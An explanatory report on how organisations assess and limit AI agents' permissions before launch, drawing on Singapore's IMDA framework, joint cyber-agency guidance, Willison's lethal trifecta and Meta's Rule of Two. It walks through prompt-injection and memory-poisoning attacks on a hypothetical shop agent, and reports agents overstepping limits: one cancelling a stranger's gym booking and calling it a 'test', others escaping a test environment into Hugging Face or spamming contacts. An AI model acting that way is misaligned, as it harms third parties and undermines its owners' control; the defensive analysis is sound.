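# Limiting what an AI agent can affect: risk assessment, design limits, traceability and control before deployment

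## What an AI agent can affect, and why limits are set before launch

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with some independence from people. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and automate office work. An ordinary chatbot's mistake gives someone a wrong answer, but the same mistake by an agent may lead it to refund the wrong order or email one customer's address to another. The extent of the damage depends largely on what the agent's owner allowed it to access.

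A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that handles 1,000 requests in a 10-hour day. The agent can access 200,000 customer records and send email, and it issues about 200 refunds a day, averaging $30 each. Before launch, someone at the shop has to decide which of those powers the agent needs and what will happen when it misuses one.

### From a request to an action

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of an agent. The central part is the model, which takes in text and produces text. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and what it should and shouldn't do. Memory holds information from earlier conversations or outside sources. The model can plan by writing out the steps a task needs, and it acts on those steps through tools. Protocols are the standard ways of connecting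 these parts. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to each other.

IMDA added the last two parts, controls and logging, only in the May 2026 version. Controls are access rights, automatic filters and requirements for human approval. Logs record what the agent did. An agent can run without either, which is a good reason to count them as parts rather than optional extras.

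Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The software around the model combines that message with the shop's instructions, anything relevant from memory and a description of the available tools, then sends the whole text to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model, which outputs a request to refund $30, and the payment system issues the refund. The loop runs once more to email the customer, then ends.

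The model only produces text. Other software turns some of that text into a payment, so a limit can be placed between the text and the payment. Whatever a tool returns, including anything a stranger wrote in it, is also added to the text the model works from.

### Action-space and autonomy

Two properties of an agent are easy to run together. Its *action-space* is the range of actions open to it, set by its tools and the permissions on them. Its *autonomy* is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent in four settings:

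| | Narrow action-space | Wide action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | Sees lists of files, needs approval to open one, cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or along a fixed procedure |
| **High autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features on its own |

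The shop's agent belongs at the bottom right if it pays refunds without asking anyone. The shop could move it left by taking away the refund tool, or up by making a member of staff approve each refund. Removing the tool gives stronger protection because the agent can no longer pay a refund at all. With an approval step, it can still pay a wrong refund if the person approving it isn't paying attention.

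Some design choices give an agent many more possible actions at once. A computer-use agent operates a screen, keyboard and browser, so it can do more or less anything a person could do at the same computer, and nobody has listed its possible actions in advance.

### The vocabulary of limits

Say the shop wants to cap refunds at $50. It could write the cap into the agent's instructions. A rule given to the model in words is a *prompt instruction*, and the model may misread it, lose track of it in a long conversation or fail to follow it. The shop could instead set the payment system to reject any refund above $50. This would be an *enforced limit*, which is applied by software outside the model and cannot be overridden by the model's output. IMDA advises organisations to prefer enforced limits, especially for higher-risk actions. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in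 fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a filter that is itself a model can work better.

The difference between a prompt instruction and a cap in the payment system matters most under attack. *Prompt injection* is text placed in material the agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompts lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the shop, the text might arrive inside a complaint and tell the agent that the $50 rule no longer applies. This could override a prompt instruction, because the model receives the shop's words and the attacker's words in the same stream, but it wouldn't change the cap in the payment system. The cap would still allow any number of $49 refunds, so the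 shop would also want a daily limit on the total refunded.

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the tools, data and rights its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. For example, the shop could let its agent see only the record of the customer who wrote in, and only while the request is open, instead of all 200,000 records all the time. The six agencies mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

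What an agent can do often differs from what its designers meant to allow. Its *effective permissions* are what its credentials and surroundings actually allow. If the shop intended read-only access but runs the agent under a staff account that can also export the customer table, the agent can export it too. Effective permissions determine the *scope of impact*, which is everything the agent could read, change or set off if it erred or an attacker hijacked it. How bad an action is also depends on its *reversibility*, meaning whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo it. The shop may recover a mistaken refund with some effort, but it cannot recall an email that a stranger has read.

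The remaining terms concern people's hold on the agent:

- *Traceability* is the ability to establish afterwards which agent did what, for whom and with what authority. If an accountant queries a refund months later, the shop can find the request behind it and the rule that permitted it.
- *Delegation* is the passing of authority from a person or agent to another agent, within stated limits. The support agent might hand a late parcel to a courier's agent, along with the right to see one tracking number.
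- *Controllability* is the ability of people to approve, pause, correct, stop or withdraw authority from an agent. A duty manager who can switch off refunds while the agent goes on answering questions has some of it.

The *residual risk* is the danger left once all these safeguards are in place. IMDA says that some will always remain, and that the organisation has to decide whether it can accept it.

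### Why decide before launch

The simplest argument for setting limits before launch is that agents can work faster than people can check them. The shop's agent finishes a request every 36 seconds on average. If each check took three minutes, checking every request would occupy five people all day, and checking only the refunds would occupy one. IMDA warns that agents act too fast for oversight to catch unauthorised actions reliably before they do harm, and that people who must approve things continuously grow tired of alerts and start trusting the machine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents can outpace human monitoring.

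Testing helps, but it can't cover everything. If the shop's agent has five tools and can make eight calls on a request, there are 5^8, or 390,625, possible sequences of calls, even before counting differences in what each call contains. Running every sequence once would take over a year at the shop's normal pace. Most of them are absurd and will never occur, so a decent test suite can still cover the common cases, but the harmful sequence may well be one of the absurd ones. Passing a test once is also weak evidence of safety, because the same prompt can produce different actions, and the six agencies caution that agents may behave differently while they are being evaluated.

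If an agent never has a permission, nobody needs to test how it uses it. Removing the refund tool leaves 4^8, or 65,536, sequences. That eliminates about 83 per cent of the original sequences, including every one in which a refund went wrong, without anyone having to think of them individually. This is the best argument for setting limits at the design stage, and it holds however clever or confused the model turns out to be.

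Limits on an agent's rights protect an organisation only to the extent that they are enforced without gaps. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia whose user wanted a place in a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. Its effective permissions included this power, although nobody had granted it. In a much larger incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the company's agents escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete a task. More capable agents are more likely to find gaps, which is a reason both to spend more effort on the limits before launch and not to rely on them alone.

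A serious objection to setting limits before launch is that nobody fully knows what an agent needs until it runs. The shop might discover in its first week that many complaints concern gifts, where the person complaining is not the person who paid, and that an agent limited to the complainant's own record cannot help. Designers who try to foresee every such need will tend to grant too much access. IMDA concedes that today's authorisation systems mostly work with fixed scopes, while agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the task and the risk. It also wants organisations to reassess the risks, and tighten the limits if necessary, when monitoring finds something unusual.

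This seems right, but it is a stronger objection to limits that never change than to limits set early. A limit that is too tight soon leads to refused calls and annoyed customers, while one that is too loose may go unnoticed until the agent does something it should have prevented, so it makes sense to start with narrow limits and widen them as evidence supports it. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds the government's digital services, did roughly this with coding agents from October 2025. It began with its own employees and lower-risk systems, barred connections through the Model Context Protocol, and built the controls for those connections while the first phase was running.

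Limits also need to be reviewed after launch. In a hypothetical scenario from the six agencies, an organisation reviews a procurement agent's broad permissions only once, at first deployment. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises one low-risk tool gains the power to approve payments.

### Where the approach was set out

Much of this was ordinary security practice long before AI agents existed. Three nonbinding documents from 2026 apply it to agents.

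Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the IMDA framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), presented it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises deploying agents responsibly. The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May, was updated on 5 June and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA wrote the framework for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Under its main part, they must assess and bound the risks upfront. The other three parts cover human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities.

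Members of Parliament have pressed the government on whether the framework will stay voluntary. Asked in May what would turn it from a "voluntary code" into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, MDDI (2026) named no trigger, but described the framework as guidance and promised adjustments as uses evolve. Asked in August about mandatory requirements, MDDI (2026) again pointed to the framework as guidance, and to an earlier reply on regulating high-risk AI. On 7 October, a senior minister of state told Parliament that existing regulation, including rules on reporting incidents, covers agents, and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen its safeguards for more autonomous systems (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A week later, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, which builds on the framework.

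The six agencies published their guidance for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry in May 2026. They are the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their advice is stricter than that of Singapore's IMDA, which leaves more room to judge each use by its risks and benefits. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would rule out the shop's agent, which handles personal data and pays out money.

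The third document, on agentic risk management, is a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety. It came out in July, after a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May. It synthesises research and industry practice for people who build or deploy models and agents and for the cloud platforms that host them. Its contributors call the findings exploratory. They propose ten principles. Three concern design: least privilege, traceable identity and auditable records. Three concern testing and deployment: validation before release, resilience to attack, and stability when several agents interact. The other four apply while the agent runs: continuous checks on its behaviour, a way to interrupt it, reasoning that people can follow, and human oversight. Under least privilege, an agent's permissions should not only be chosen carefully at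 launch but also change to fit its current task, and any increase should require explicit authorisation.

All three documents recommend least privilege, but they are not independent of one another. IMDA staff served on the steering committee and secretariat for the companion report, which cites IMDA's framework in support of least privilege and takes its list of hazards partly from the six agencies' guidance. Their agreement is good evidence of what specialists now advise, but weaker evidence that the advice works.

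## How access to sensitive data and the power to act raise the stakes

The hypothetical shop's support agent has five tools. It can look up customer records, ask a courier's agent where a parcel is, issue refunds, send email, and save notes to a memory that it reads again in later conversations. The shop has a sensible reason for each tool, but with all five the agent could do a lot of damage.

### Five kinds of harm

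IMDA sorts the damage agents do into five types. An *erroneous action* is a mistake, such as refunding the wrong order. How much it matters depends on the action, since a wrong date is a nuisance for a meeting, but for a medical appointment it can affect someone's health. An *unauthorised action* falls outside what the agent may do, such as paying a refund that company policy reserves for a manager. The refund may be reasonable, so a shop that judges its agent only by results will miss the violation.

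*Biased actions* treat people unfairly. IMDA's examples are choosing suppliers, awarding grants and hiring. The shop's agent might accept complaints written in fluent English more readily than clumsily written ones, and nobody would notice the bias from a single refund. A *data breach* exposes or manipulates sensitive data. *Disruption of connected systems* includes an agent deleting the code behind a live service or flooding another company's system with requests.

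These harms don't require an attacker. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) describes Chris Boyd, a software engineer who used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. This is one man's account of software he calls half-baked, but it shows how much harm an agent can do with one extra permission.

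### What an agent adds to a chatbot's risks

Chatbots already invent facts, show bias and leak data, and agents have the same problems. An agent with write access can also change the data. A wrong change may be harder to spot than a leak, because people go on relying on the altered record. If a shop's agent overwrites a customer's delivery address, the next parcel goes to the wrong house, and an employee who checks the label will find that it matches the record.

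IMDA treats persistent memory as an added risk for any agent with access to sensitive data, because the agent can carry that data from one session to another. It can also carry false information forward, which makes mistakes last longer. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists memory poisoning, the planting of false or malicious material in an agent's memory, among the risks particular to agents. Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that claims for broken crockery no longer need a photo as proof, and the agent saves this. It may then apply the false rule to every later claim.

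Errors also carry forward within a single task. In IMDA's example, an agent managing a supply chain invents a stock figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. If the shop's agent makes eight calls on a request and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all eight right in 0.99^8, or about 92 per cent, of requests. About 77 of the day's 1,000 requests would then contain at least one error. Many of those errors would be trivial, and the agent might correct some of them. But an agent that looks up the wrong customer on its first call can do the rest of the task for the wrong person, even if it makes the other seven calls correctly.

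### Dangerous combinations

Reading a customer's email, looking up a record and sending a reply are each harmless alone, but an agent that can do all three may let a stranger steal the customer database. Simon Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and listed its three parts: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

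The attack starts with a prompt injection. In Willison's example, an attacker emails someone's assistant, claims that its owner wants password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address, and asks it to delete them from the inbox afterwards. The untrusted email contains the instruction, the inbox holds the sensitive data, and the forwarding tool sends that data to the attacker. An agent that can load images from the web can also leak data by putting it in an image's URL.

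Willison named more than a dozen products in which people had found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They did not have to make the model immune to injected text, which is decent evidence for assessing an agent's capabilities in combination.

Meta turned the idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to have no more than two of three properties in one session, for as long as nobody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs at least human approval or some other reliable check. The properties resemble Willison's, but two of them are broader:

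| Willison | Meta | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | A: processes untrustworthy inputs | Reads customers' emails |
| Private data | B: can access sensitive systems or private data | Reads customer records, reaches the payment system |
| External communication | C: changes state or communicates externally | Sends email, issues refunds |

Meta describes a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the contents of its user's inbox. The developer could remove the bot's exposure to untrusted input by letting it read mail only from trusted senders. Alternatively, the developer could run it somewhere with no sensitive data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's capabilities can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose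 its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The shop has fewer options. Its support agent has to read strangers' emails and is not much use if it cannot see orders, so the shop would have to restrict C, the agent's power to act. Letting the agent reply only to the person who wrote in is not a reliable safeguard, because that person may be the attacker. Under Meta's rule, the agent as designed shouldn't send mail or pay refunds without a further check.

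Filtering out malicious emails is a less reliable alternative because attackers can keep trying. If a filter catches 95 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from their failures. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper with 14 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (discussed in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, one of the 12, let through 28 per cent of fixed attacks but 99 per cent of the automated adaptive ones.

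Willison welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, and an injected instruction can do harm without stealing data, for example by issuing a $500 refund. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which originally marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input combined with the power to change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

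Ayzenberg's reply keeps the rule valid, but the rule then depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. A second shop agent, for example, might answer questions on the shop's public social media page and see no customer data. Its designers might well say that it lacks sensitive access (B), but an attacker could still get it to post abuse in the shop's name.

The larger gap is damage that happens without an attacker. Meta says its rule is not sufficient protection against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. One of its examples, a coding agent that changes live systems but reads only trusted material, satisfies the rule but could still break those systems by mistake.

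### The confused deputy

Some of the worst combinations involve a person with few rights and an agent with many. A *confused deputy* is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses to do what they could not do themselves. The six agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate illustrate this with the hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions the organisation reviewed only once.

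To reduce friction, the organisation gives this agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. An attacker who has compromised a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent has the rights to carry them out, so it changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Because a trusted agent performed every action, the logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

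The attacker didn't need to break into the financial system. The organisation relied on the agent's access rights to protect the payments but did little to protect the agent itself, so the payments were only as secure as the weakest tool in the workflow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns of the same gap: a valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it does not establish which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

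An insider can exploit a confused deputy too. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company devices. When someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both.

Ordinary software can often avoid this kind of confusion by keeping commands strictly separate from data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that language models inherently make no such distinction, and called them "inherently confusable" deputies. Training and filters try to add the distinction afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's David C, who advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a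 language model.

### The gym-booking incident

In the Australian gym case, nobody attacked the agent, which was an OpenClaw assistant running on Anthropic's Claude. ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a man named Andrew, who works in the AI industry, had asked it for a place in a morning class. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent used a flaw in the booking software to reserve classes months ahead, which the gym does not allow.

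Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) adds that Andrew then asked the agent to move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the software let any user cancel anyone's reservation. It cancelled the reservation of the person at the head of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. The agent told him it had "tested" the cancellation, but the other customer had lost their place.

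When Andrew asked the agent to undo it, the agent replied, "bad news — I can't add them back". PhoneArena explains that the software checked authorisation for creating a reservation or joining the waiting list, but not for cancelling. The agent could therefore remove a stranger but not restore them.

The public evidence comes mainly from Andrew and his chat with the agent. Neither Anthropic nor the booking software's developer had responded to requests for comment when Engadget published its article. Engadget also suspected that some stories of rogue agents serve as marketing. Still, Andrew's account is specific and technically plausible. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's publication, also traces the incident to inadequate authorisation checks.

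In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the removal as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. It recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly where they may affect other users or outside services. Engadget's writer questioned whether Andrew should have had to add "without hacking anything" to his request for a gym class. The objection is fair, because nobody can list every bad shortcut in advance. Requiring approval before the agent changed anyone else's booking would not have depended on such a list.

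The incident doesn't fit the rules on combinations well, since the reported events involved neither injected text nor stolen data. A list of what Andrew had granted wouldn't have revealed the danger either, because the flaw was in someone else's software.

### Mapping the agent's reach

Before launch, the shop can map its agent's reach in four steps. It lists everything the agent touches, records the effective permissions, traces where untrusted text can travel, and writes down how things could go wrong. The list should include tools, credentials, data stores, memory, other agents and the outsiders whom the agent's actions affect. For the hypothetical shop, the first two steps might produce this:

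| What the agent touches | What the shop intended | What the agent can actually do | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Read the record of the person writing in | Read all 200,000 records, edit addresses and cancel orders | Any customer |
| Refund tool | Refund broken or missing goods | Refund any order in full, with no daily limit | The shop |
| Outgoing mail | Answer the customer | Send any text to any address | Customers and other recipients |
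| Memory | Remember customers' preferences | Save text from any conversation and read it in all later ones | Later customers |
| Courier's agent | Ask where a parcel is | Send the courier any text and read any text in reply | The courier and people expecting parcels |

The most useful part of the table is the difference between the second and third columns. The shop cannot fill in the third column from its design documents, which record only intentions. Someone has to inspect each credential's settings and try forbidden actions with it on a test copy of the system. The shop can't test the courier's live system this way, since that would repeat what Andrew's agent did. It can ask the courier which requests its system refuses, and until it gets a clear answer, it should assume that the courier's checks may be incomplete.

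IMDA recommends *taint tracing* for the third step, which means following untrusted data through every workflow it can enter. The shop starts by marking any text that an outsider can write. Once the model has read marked text, the shop marks the model's output too, because nobody can be sure which words influenced it. Three routes then stand out:

- Customer's email → model → refund tool → money leaves the shop.
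- Customer's email → model → customer records → model → outgoing mail → personal data leaves the shop.
- Customer's email → model → memory → a later conversation → refund tool or outgoing mail.

The route through memory is the hardest to investigate, because the conversation in which the money is paid out may contain nothing suspicious. Tracing also reveals less obvious entry points for untrusted text. These include the courier's replies and the delivery instructions that customers typed into an order form years ago, which are still untrusted even though they are now stored in the shop's own database.

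Taint tracing shows where barriers would block a route through the shop's system, which is just before the refund tool, the outgoing mail and the memory. It won't neatly separate the safe parts of the system from the unsafe ones, because data passes through a language model and nearly everything is marked after the first email.

The last step is *threat modelling*, which means systematically looking for ways an attacker could compromise the system. IMDA recommends it because describing specific sequences of events makes a risk assessment more rigorous, and advises keeping the threat model up to date. The agencies suggest starting from published threat catalogues, such as those from the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS. The shop should write scenarios for accidents in the same way. A useful scenario covers who or what causes the problem, which permissions are used, what is lost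 and how anyone would notice.

If one lookup can return 50 records, an injected instruction could steal 350 by using seven of the agent's eight calls for lookups and the last to email the records out. Copying the whole database would take 572 such emails. Sending them all in one day would equal more than half of the agent's usual daily traffic, and someone would probably notice. At 20 a day, the theft would take 29 days and might pass for ordinary complaints.

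An accident could start with the courier's agent wrongly reporting 100 parcels as lost. If all 100 customers wrote in, the shop's agent might refund $3,000, which is 50% more than it pays out on a normal day, and the parcels would then arrive. In another accident, similar to the gym example, the agent could cancel a stranger's order to free up a sold-out teapot for a customer who badly wants one. The shop never meant to allow that, but the table shows that the agent could do it.

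The agencies describe a support desk much like the shop's. An organisation adds another company's scheduling component to its support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on old authorisation decisions, it can use sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check on every request. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. For its own map to show this risk, the shop would need to record who supplied each component, which other agents it can reach, and whether the system checks each permission at every request or only at start-up.

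## Scoring the risk and deciding how much to let the agent do

The shop's staff don't have time to guard equally against every danger on the map of their agent. They have to rank the dangers, then decide for each kind of action whether the agent may take it alone, needs someone's approval or shouldn't take it at all. IMDA says risk depends on impact (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is), and lists factors that raise each. It sets no weights, scale or cut-off, so two organisations could apply the same list to the same agent and reach different answers.

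### What makes a mistake costly

Errors matter more in some tasks than in others. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. It also considers how many business processes depend on the agent and how critical they are. If the shop's warehouse starts sending out replacements based on the agent's notes, a wrong note does more harm than it used to, even though nobody has changed the agent.

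Access to sensitive data raises the impact because the agent could leak it. Access to outside systems does too, since the agent might send them data they shouldn't have or disrupt them with too many requests. The shop's agent has both kinds of access, through the customer records and the courier's agent.

The risk score also depends on the scope of the agent's actions. An agent with write access is rated riskier than one with read access, and an agent that controls a whole computer is rated riskier than one with a few predefined tools.

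The last impact factor is reversibility. Besides emails to outsiders, IMDA mentions changes that are hard to reverse because of what they lead to, such as a contract or a sale. At the shop, an employee can restore a wrongly cancelled teapot order in seconds, but not if someone else has since bought the last teapot. Reversibility probably deserves more weight than the other factors, because catching a mistake afterwards only helps if it can still be undone.

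### What makes a mistake likely

More autonomy makes an agent less predictable. An agent that follows a written procedure has fewer chances to go wrong than one that chooses every step. Complex tasks have a similar effect. IMDA contrasts the fairly simple task of pulling action points out of a meeting transcript with the more complex one of applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders.

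Exposure to outside content makes prompt injection more likely, so an agent that reads only a knowledge base maintained by trusted colleagues is safer than one that reads the open web. Outside systems appear on both of IMDA's lists because harm can go in either direction. The agent can harm the courier by flooding it with requests, and a customer's email can harm the shop by hijacking the agent.

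Third-party operation raises the likelihood because the organisation may see and control less of what the agent does. System complexity raises it because agents that hand work to each other can behave in unexpected ways. IMDA warns that the factors can compound, as when an agent has a complex task and a lot of autonomy.

These likelihood factors are harder to score than the impact factors. The shop can count the records its agent can reach, but it cannot look up how often the agent will misread a complaint.

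### From scores to permissions

The shop can choose among four arrangements:

- **No agent.** Ordinary software follows fixed steps. IMDA calls this a deterministic workflow and says that it suits some uses better than an agent does.
- **The agent proposes.** Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from tax and property documents, but people validate the memo and make the decisions.
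- **The agent acts with approval.** A person may have to approve every significant step, or only critical ones, such as payments above a set amount.
- **The agent acts alone.** People may audit its actions afterwards.

Suppose the shop pays some refunds by bank transfer and is considering whether to let the agent change customers' account details. Its team scores this power and two existing ones from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. All the scores are invented:

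| Action | Plausible result of a mistake | Can the shop undo it? | Impact | Likelihood | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about delivery times | A customer waits in on the wrong day | Usually, with a correction | 1 | 3 | Agent acts alone |
| Refund $30 | The shop pays a false claim | Sometimes, with effort | 2 | 3 | Agent acts with approval |
| Change a customer's bank details | A thief receives the customer's refunds | The record, yes; the money, probably not | 4 | 2 | No agent |

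A question about delivery times needs only published information, so the shop can cut off the agent's access to customer records while it answers. This also satisfies Meta's Rule of Two, because the agent still reads untrusted emails and sends mail but can no longer access private data.

Having an employee approve every refund would be expensive, because it would take that person all day to protect about $6,000. If the payment system sent money only to the card that paid for the order and rejected second refunds, the shop could reasonably let the agent handle small claims alone after a trial period.

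An agent adds almost nothing when a customer changes their bank details, because the customer already knows the new account number. A form can collect it and confirm the change with a code sent to the phone number on file, so the agent need only send a link to the form. If a language model handled the change instead, thieves could try to trick it into changing a customer's details.

Giving the whole agent a single score would lead to worse decisions than scoring each action. Suppose the day's 1,000 requests consist of 795 questions, 200 refunds and five changes of bank details. The average impact is about 1.2, which looks harmless, and a shop that relied on it would let the agent change bank details on its own. If the shop instead gave the whole agent its worst score, 4, it might require approval for everything and need five people to do the checking. If it scored each action, it would need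 only one person, and the agent wouldn't handle bank details at all.

Scoring actions separately can miss dangerous sequences. Looking up a record and sending an email may each get a low score, but together they can leak customers' data. The shop should also score each route on its map, from the untrusted text to the harm, as if it were one action.

### How Dayos and MSD sort their agents' work

IMDA published case studies from two companies that use such tiers. Both are the companies' own accounts, and neither includes the agents' error rates.

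Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its ServiceNow ticketing system with an agent that receives every internal IT request. It says that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licensing costs. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type in one of three tiers:

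| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Checks logs, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
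| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

For Tier 1, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Dayos argues this is enough because its staff can correct any Tier 1 error without lasting damage. Dayos may automate some Tier 3 actions later, once it has tested safeguards such as anomaly detection in real use.

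The question about human review is a useful addition to IMDA's factors. If nobody can realistically check each step, requiring approval gives little protection, and the company should choose a different safeguard or not use the agent for that task.

The contents of Tier 1 are more doubtful. Dayos can reset a password again, but it can't undo what an impostor did while logged in. The user's confirmation wouldn't help, since the impostor would be the one confirming, and a sample audit might come too late or miss the ticket. Dayos may have identity checks that its short account leaves out, but "access requests" is still a broad category that could include both a shared calendar and the payroll. Those carry very different risks, so a single score for a ticket type can hide a dangerous action, just as a single score for a whole agent can.

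MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses agents for work such as preparing clinical trial protocols and reviewing documents. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors that include what they may do, which data they can use and how closely people oversee them. The level determines the review:

- Lower levels go through a lightweight process.
- Middle levels go through MSD's established AI impact assessment.
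- Higher levels go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate.

At the highest levels, MSD requires technical measures beyond monitoring. It is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and plans to have it in place before enabling the higher levels of autonomy. Agents built into other companies' products must by default stay inside those products, because the vendors may not have tested what happens when the agents act across several systems.

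Dayos's tiers determine what its agent may do with a ticket, while MSD's levels mainly determine how closely the company reviews an agent before approving it. MSD's approach makes sense for a company with too many agents to review them all closely, but it depends on assigning each agent the right level. If a team overlooks one powerful permission, its agent may get only the lightweight review.

### Starting from capabilities

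GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework classifies capabilities, meaning the actions a system can carry out autonomously, such as running code or making business transactions, rather than individual tools. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue that rules for individual tools soon go out of date. Several search tools also do much the same thing, while a single GitHub connection can both read code and change it.

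The framework lists known risks for each capability and recommended controls for each risk. It also covers risks from the agent's components, such as its memory, and from the system's design, such as its access controls. The shop's agent would have at least three of the listed capabilities: business transactions (refunds), official communication (emails in the shop's name), and file and data management (customer records). A developer with no security training could look these up and find risks that might not have occurred to anyone at the shop.

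The organisation then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum for each. Only risks that reach both minimums require specific controls. Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems:

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Searches the web and writes reports | Builds web apps for people who don't program |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
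| Minimum impact and likelihood | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Risks that need controls | 10 | 25 |
| Example | Prompt injection through a website: impact 4, likelihood 5 | Deleting database tables or files: impact 3, likelihood 4 |

The Researcher's 10 risks lead to 17 controls. Vibe Coder has more risks to treat, partly because it can do more and partly because its hypothetical owner is more cautious and sets a lower minimum likelihood for treating a risk.

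An organisation could sensibly use both IMDA's factors, which help it judge whether a use is dangerous, and GovTech's register, which helps it find the specific dangers and what to do about them. Khoo and colleagues suggest including in the register only risks that research or real cases support, which keeps the list manageable but leaves out new kinds of failure. They also acknowledge that risks from combinations of capabilities often remain after the controls are in place. The shop's route from customer records to outgoing mail is one such risk.

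### Where the scores mislead

Requiring a risk to reach minimum scores for both impact and likelihood can exclude a rare disaster. With the Researcher's settings, a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 needs no specific controls. GovTech's baseline controls, which apply to every system, might still cover it, but nobody would have considered whether they were enough.

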